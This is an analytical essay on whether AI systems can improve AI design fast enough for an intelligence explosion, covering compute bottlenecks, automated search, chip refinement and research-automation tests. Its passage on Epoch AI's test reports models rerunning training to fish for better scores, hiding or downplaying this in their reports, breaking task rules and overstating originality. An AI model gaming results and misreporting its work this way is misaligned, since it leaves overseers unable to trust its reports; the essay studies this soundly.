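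In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) experimentally compared a modern transformer, the architecture built around attention, with an LSTM, an older kind of neural net that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues to 10²³ operations, which is closer to the scale of the models companies build, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

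By this reckoning, two changes could account for most of the progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023. One was the move to transformers. The other, known as Chinchilla after the model that introduced it, was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. The gains from both changes grew every year as companies bought more computers, so much of the progress that seemed to come from a series of new inventions may have come from using these two on a larger scale.

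Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this would mean for an intelligence explosion. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms, *T* the compute for training and *C* the resulting ability. The usual assumption is that *C* = *A* × *T*, so better algorithms can make up for any shortage of compute. In an extreme version of scale dependence,

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 takes *C* from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 adds nothing more until there is more compute. In this example, the ingenuity that Good thought could replace extra parts achieves little without them. A company could have an excellent, fully tested design and still lack the chips to build a better machine, so the shortage would affect design in its widest sense, which includes development.

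Small-scale tests can also be misleading. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good in small models but not in large ones. The reverse can also happen. Training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but became very important with larger models. A laboratory restricted to small experiments would therefore adopt some bad ideas and discard some excellent ones. Good faced the same difficulty when he considered testing a net as large as the cortex. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this difficulty as one of the points on which the debate about a software explosion depends.

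The evidence for scale dependence has gaps, though. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, and those with LSTMs stayed below 10¹⁷, so the figure of 20,000 depends on the trend continuing for at least five more powers of ten. AI systems also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with a theory based on scale.

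Better training data may explain more of that improvement. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with about 3 per cent of the compute. But somebody had to train BERT first, so this method can match an existing model with little compute but may not be able to surpass it. In a separate post on data, Forethought argues that a shortage won't prevent an explosion, because progress in software means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the progress would continue if the supply of data stopped growing.

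The strongest reply to the argument from scale is that developers expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to search for algorithms that make the best of a fixed amount. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system trying to improve itself on fixed hardware would search in a different direction, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that further work could improve these predictions. A machine much better than people at theory might be especially good at making them. Ho is more doubtful, and asks why nobody has already found inventions that greatly improve models without extra compute, if such inventions exist.

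### Forecasts and possible tests

The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought's note gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improves at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks and leans against an explosion, but still puts the chance of something similar at about 15 per cent. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden consider a milder outcome. They give about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone produces more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it produces more than ten.

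Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their calculation, progress would keep accelerating without extra compute or staff if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in a little over a year, and its engineers reported being about four times as productive, which comes to 9 per cent a point. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to overrate such gains and staff are only one input to research. The calculation is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

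A direct test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of help and compute, then compare their progress. Ho and Whitfill call for experiments with randomised compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI systems in place of extra staff to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

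Doubling the number of researchers may not reveal much about σ, however. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2, a difference that would be hard to detect in a few teams. With ten times the researchers, effort rises 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if σ is 2. Few laboratories could hire that many people for an experiment, but they could run that many copies of an AI system, if the copies were good enough at research to stand in for people.

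## What AI systems have contributed to AI design so far

By late 2026 AI systems had sped up training programs, improved the circuits of commercial chips and trained other models. Nearly all of this was refinement, which improves the details of a machine but keeps its basic plan. A few results had much the same effect as adding hardware. No AI system in the best-documented cases gave its successors a new architecture.

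### Improvements found by search

Most of the documented improvements came from automated search. A program tries a change, a test scores the result, and the program builds on the changes that score best. People choose the starting point and write the test.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such systems. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, language models propose changes to code. By Google's account, it made one routine used in training the company's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent, or about a day in a three-month run. AlphaEvolve itself ran on Gemini models, so a machine helped to make its own successor, although it made the successor faster to train rather than more intelligent. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers.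 This freed about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power, which has the same effect as buying more computers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to Good's idea of a machine that improves itself. It is a growing collection of coding agents, each made up of a language model and a program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agents rewrite their own programs, and which ones stay in the collection depends on their scores on two programming tests. Its developers reported that the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on one test and from 14 to 31 per cent on the other. But people chose the tests and kept parts of the search procedure fixed, and the language model itself never changed.

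The company Weco built AIDE2, which improves the tools and instructions of a system that runs experiments automatically. An outer loop tries changes to that system, tests them on separate problems and keeps the better ones. This resembles what Good called a type II procedure, which changes other procedures and can itself improve with experience.

Automated architecture search gives a program more freedom by letting it change how the parts of a neural net connect. In 2019 researchers at Google started such a search from the transformer. The resulting net, the Evolved Transformer, translated as well as the large version of the original with about 38 per cent fewer parameters. But people had supplied the parts that the search could combine, and they had invented the transformer, a much bigger advance than anything the search added.

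The AI company Prime Intellect ran a contest in which agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. In each step, the training program reads a batch of text and adjusts the model's connections. The agents started with a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82 per cent of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 came second and closed 54 per cent. Prime Intellect reports that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and that the winning ingredients all resembled ones already published.

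Fable 5's progress also slowed. It saved 280 steps in the first day and only 284 in the nearly eight days after that. These diminishing returns come from one designer working on one problem, so they don't show whether a better designer would have run into the same difficulty.

More computing power can sometimes make up for this. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Locus, a system from the start-up Intology, did better than the human baseline on a test called PostTrainBench, but only by using a huge amount of computing power. In this test, agents post-train small language models, which means training them further after they have learned to predict text. Good had similarly expected that people could use money in place of ingenuity.

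### Chips

Chip design is the example that Naam and Yudkowsky argued about, and by 2026 language models were doing some of it. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models improved parts of the chip company's design by up to 14 per cent on a combined measure of power, performance and area (PPA), which are how much electricity a circuit uses, how fast it runs and how much of the chip it takes up. OpenAI said the project did about a year's engineering work in under five months.

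The Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026) that the models rewrote some of the code that describes how the circuits calculate and move data. Engineers' software then checked that every circuit still behaved exactly as before. AMD's engineers had already spent years improving the design, so the models found more than easy gains. AMD included some of the changes in a design it had recently sent for manufacture. OpenAI did not say how much of the 14 per cent gain was in speed and how much in power or area, so the chip may not be 14 per cent faster.

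This is clearly refinement, because people had fixed what each circuit must do and the models could change only how the circuit did it. That restriction also made the designs easy to test, since a program can check whether two circuits behave identically without anyone making a chip. The models could therefore produce a tested design much faster than the factory could make the chip.

### What the laboratories report

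AI companies also describe how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its agents do three days' work for every day of work its human researchers do.

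If a day's work by an agent were worth as much as a day's work by a researcher, OpenAI would have four times as much research labour as its staff could supply alone. Progress would speed up less than fourfold unless research compute also grew. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than its figures for code and experiments. Its staff still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

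OpenAI's most striking example is the model Luna. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the larger GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna autonomously from a fairly vague request. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document describing the models and their tests doesn't mention the autonomous post-training. Good's argument depends on a machine that can design something better than itself, and Sol did not do that by post-training a smaller model.

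Anthropic said in June 2026 that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help, but that this might come sooner than most institutions were ready for. The Decoder reports that, by Anthropic's account, Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in method, and people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That percentage counts the choice of a new architecture the same as the choice of the next small experiment, so people would still be the main designers if the few decisions they made were the most important ones.

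In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR tested how much a better model helps people speed up a program that gives an existing model extra training. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

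This was a pilot with a single task, and the participants didn't have to decide what was worth working on. But it measured how much a more capable machine improves the work of designing machines, which Good's argument depends on and most evaluations leave out. METR's wider tests suggest that such gains will continue. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

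### An attempt to invent a training method

In search, chip refinement and well-defined tasks, people supply the main idea. Epoch AI tested whether AI could supply it too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval, in which a model has to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and that the model had never seen.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had to devise a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI set the problem, the starting code and the measures of success, and the models had to do everything else, from thinking of ideas to analysing the results. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, equivalent to running one AI chip for 125 days, and no internet access. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO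 is closer to a refinement than to a new principle, because it changes how a finished neural net learns in later training but not the net's parts or how they are connected.

Neither came close to SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that improvement seemed to come from copying methods Sol already had. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

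Both models overstated their results in their reports. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and picked good scores. Scores vary by chance, so this can make a worthless method look useful. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. Fable 5 wrote while working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with higher scores. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described the methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating rather than confusion.

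The reruns are a serious problem for a series of machines that each design the next, because a machine that passed on changes that only seemed to help might produce a successor no better than itself. Minsky thought that a machine could improve itself once it could recognise an improvement. These models wrote that the reruns would inflate their scores, but reported the scores anyway. A person therefore had to check everything, which Owen and Bye think makes AI much less useful for research.

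Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so they no longer had to invent the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The models lacked ideas, and they also had trouble getting a good one to work.

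The comparison used only one human method, SDPO, which is a small sample and was a demanding choice. Researchers publish the ideas that work, so the models were compared with a success rather than a typical research project. Most human researchers given the same chips and instructions might also have failed. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

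### Two open research questions

Some valuable research has no score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of research by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers and asking the original authors to judge the answers. The authors had spent months on those questions, and the agents couldn't look up the findings. One paper was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how well people can control those personalities. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for.

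The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional money for experiments, and full web access. It could also get its drafts reviewed by another copy of the model and three outside AI tools. The researchers then scored the agents' papers as they would for a leading AI conference.

| Criterion | Paper on personalities | Paper on tables of data |
|---|---|---|
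| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections, but the agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing set-ups and wrote complete papers. Of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The agents' first ideas were also sensible and close to the authors' own starting ideas.

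The two agents went wrong in deciding what to do with their ideas. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and spent the rest of their time on less interesting ideas. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent. When the reviewing tools found fundamental faults, the agents added caveats to their papers instead of starting again. Fable 5.1 similarly abandoned SDPO after a few failures, even though it was known to work.

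This matters for Good's argument because he expected people to design the first machine by guessing, trying and correcting. That method requires knowing whether a failed trial is evidence against the idea or only shows that the trial was flawed. The agents could keep running experiments but were poor at telling the difference.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misreported experiments, unlike the models in Epoch AI's test. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. They were different models from Epoch AI's, which may explain the contrast, but they also had no target score to beat.

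Other AI-written papers have done better. The AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers that were submitted to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reviewers at AI conferences are too inconsistent for this to mean much. When the organisers of a leading conference had two committees judge the same papers, they found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes.

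The evaluation method also has faults. The judges knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two questions can't represent all of AI research. A further test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably didn't cause them.

### Mathematics, where a proof is its own test

AI systems did far better at mathematics in the same months. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, it is intractable in general to get even slightly closer to the best solution than a standard method does.

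The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for many years. Moshkovitz found the AI's paper almost unreadable without help from another AI, but saw that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here spreads a message over a longer string of symbols, so that a test can detect errors by checking only a few of them. The new code differed from both the "long code" and the "short code" that researchers already had. Moshkovitz suspected that a proof with a more natural code might also exist.

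The new code is the best evidence from 2026 that AI can come up with a new principle, though the principle belongs to mathematics rather than AI design. The code counts against the view that language models can only recombine what people have written. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three human researchers working on the same problem hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

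In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's models. At first no human understood the proof, but people could already be confident that it was right because it came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the Lean version as 17.4 million lines, which is too long for anyone to check by hand.

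A proof is like a design that can be checked without building or running anything, because the specification contains everything a checker needs and the rules are completely known. Testing a training method, however, requires training a model with it, which uses GPU-hours and gives a result that varies by chance.

Some of the new mathematics concerns the work AI chips do. Neural nets spend most of their computing on multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. One of OpenAI's October results was a method for multiplying *n*-by-*n* matrices in which the work grows as *n*^(9/4). Doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools and about 5.2 for the best earlier one. But the formula describes only how the work grows, and methods with record-breaking formulas have usually been slower than simple ones at the sizes people use. The same release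 included a faster method for multiplying whole numbers, but by Aaronson's rough formula it would reduce the work for a trillion-digit number by less than one part in a trillion. These are new principles, but they may never make an AI system faster.

In November OpenAI's models also proved that no method can do better than 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found this more surprising than the method, and had expected a proof of any such limit to be extremely hard. For Good's argument, the limit is a small but definite example of a ceiling. No designer, however intelligent, can find a general method of exact matrix multiplication whose work grows more slowly, though it might still find a neural net that needs less multiplication.

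### Tasks with and without a clear test

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where answers are easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They point out that most evaluations of AI as an AI researcher use verifiable tasks, and argue that forecasts of explosive progress rely too much on these evaluations.

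The contrast between the Lean proofs and the two rejected papers fits this well, but it isn't independent support, because all three also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues. That study measured open-ended research only once, in mid-2026. Showing that the gap is growing requires repeating the measurement, which they plan to do.

Epoch AI's test doesn't fit this division well, because the models did badly even though the test had clear measures of success. The amount of computing a check takes may matter more than whether a check is possible. A model can check a step in a proof with very little computing and be certain of the answer, but 3,000 GPU-hours allow only a limited number of training runs, and chance affects every one. Trials in the training contest also took a lot of computing, and Fable 5 did well there, but agents in that contest could succeed by combining known methods,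 whereas Epoch AI asked for a new one.

The chasm matters more for an intelligence explosion if progress in AI depends on open-ended research than if it depends on improving well-defined scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much each contributes. If improving scores is enough, AI systems could soon take over most of the work, and the weaknesses the reviewers found would hardly slow them. If progress depends on occasional inventions like the transformer, a system that can only refine existing designs would have to wait for people to supply the next invention.

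AI might also get better at open-ended research by learning from its own criticism. The AI reviewers in the study repeatedly rejected the agents' papers, for many of the same reasons as the human judges. Developers could reward a model for producing research that such a reviewer accepts. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewer could recognise a good one or would have rejected anything.

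### Why the results don't test Good's claim

No AI system of 2026 is ultraintelligent in Good's sense, which requires a machine to far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Current systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but they can't match the inventors of SDPO at designing training methods.

AI systems' failures at design don't refute Good's argument. If designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that is worse at it than people is by definition not ultraintelligent, however capable it is at everything else.

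The successes don't confirm the claim either, because people wrote AlphaEvolve's tests, decided what AMD's circuits had to do and trained the neural nets inside all these systems. People and machines produced these results together, in the kind of partnership Good expected to come first.

The evidence is more useful for assessing the premises that later writers added. Thorstad distinguished intelligence from design ability, and the gap between mathematics and AI research shows that a machine can be extraordinary at one kind of intellectual work and mediocre at another, seemingly similar kind. Success in mathematics alone is therefore a poor reason to expect an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's argument requires only one ability that can be used to improve itself, and programming is still a good candidate. The Darwin Gödel Machine became better at programming by rewriting its own code, but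 the neural network that code relied on stayed the same.

To test the proportionality thesis, researchers need measurements from each generation of machines. METR's pilot provides one comparison between two models. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat its test, which could show whether newer models also invent better training methods. Each repeat will need a new human invention, because models soon learn the old ones from their training data.
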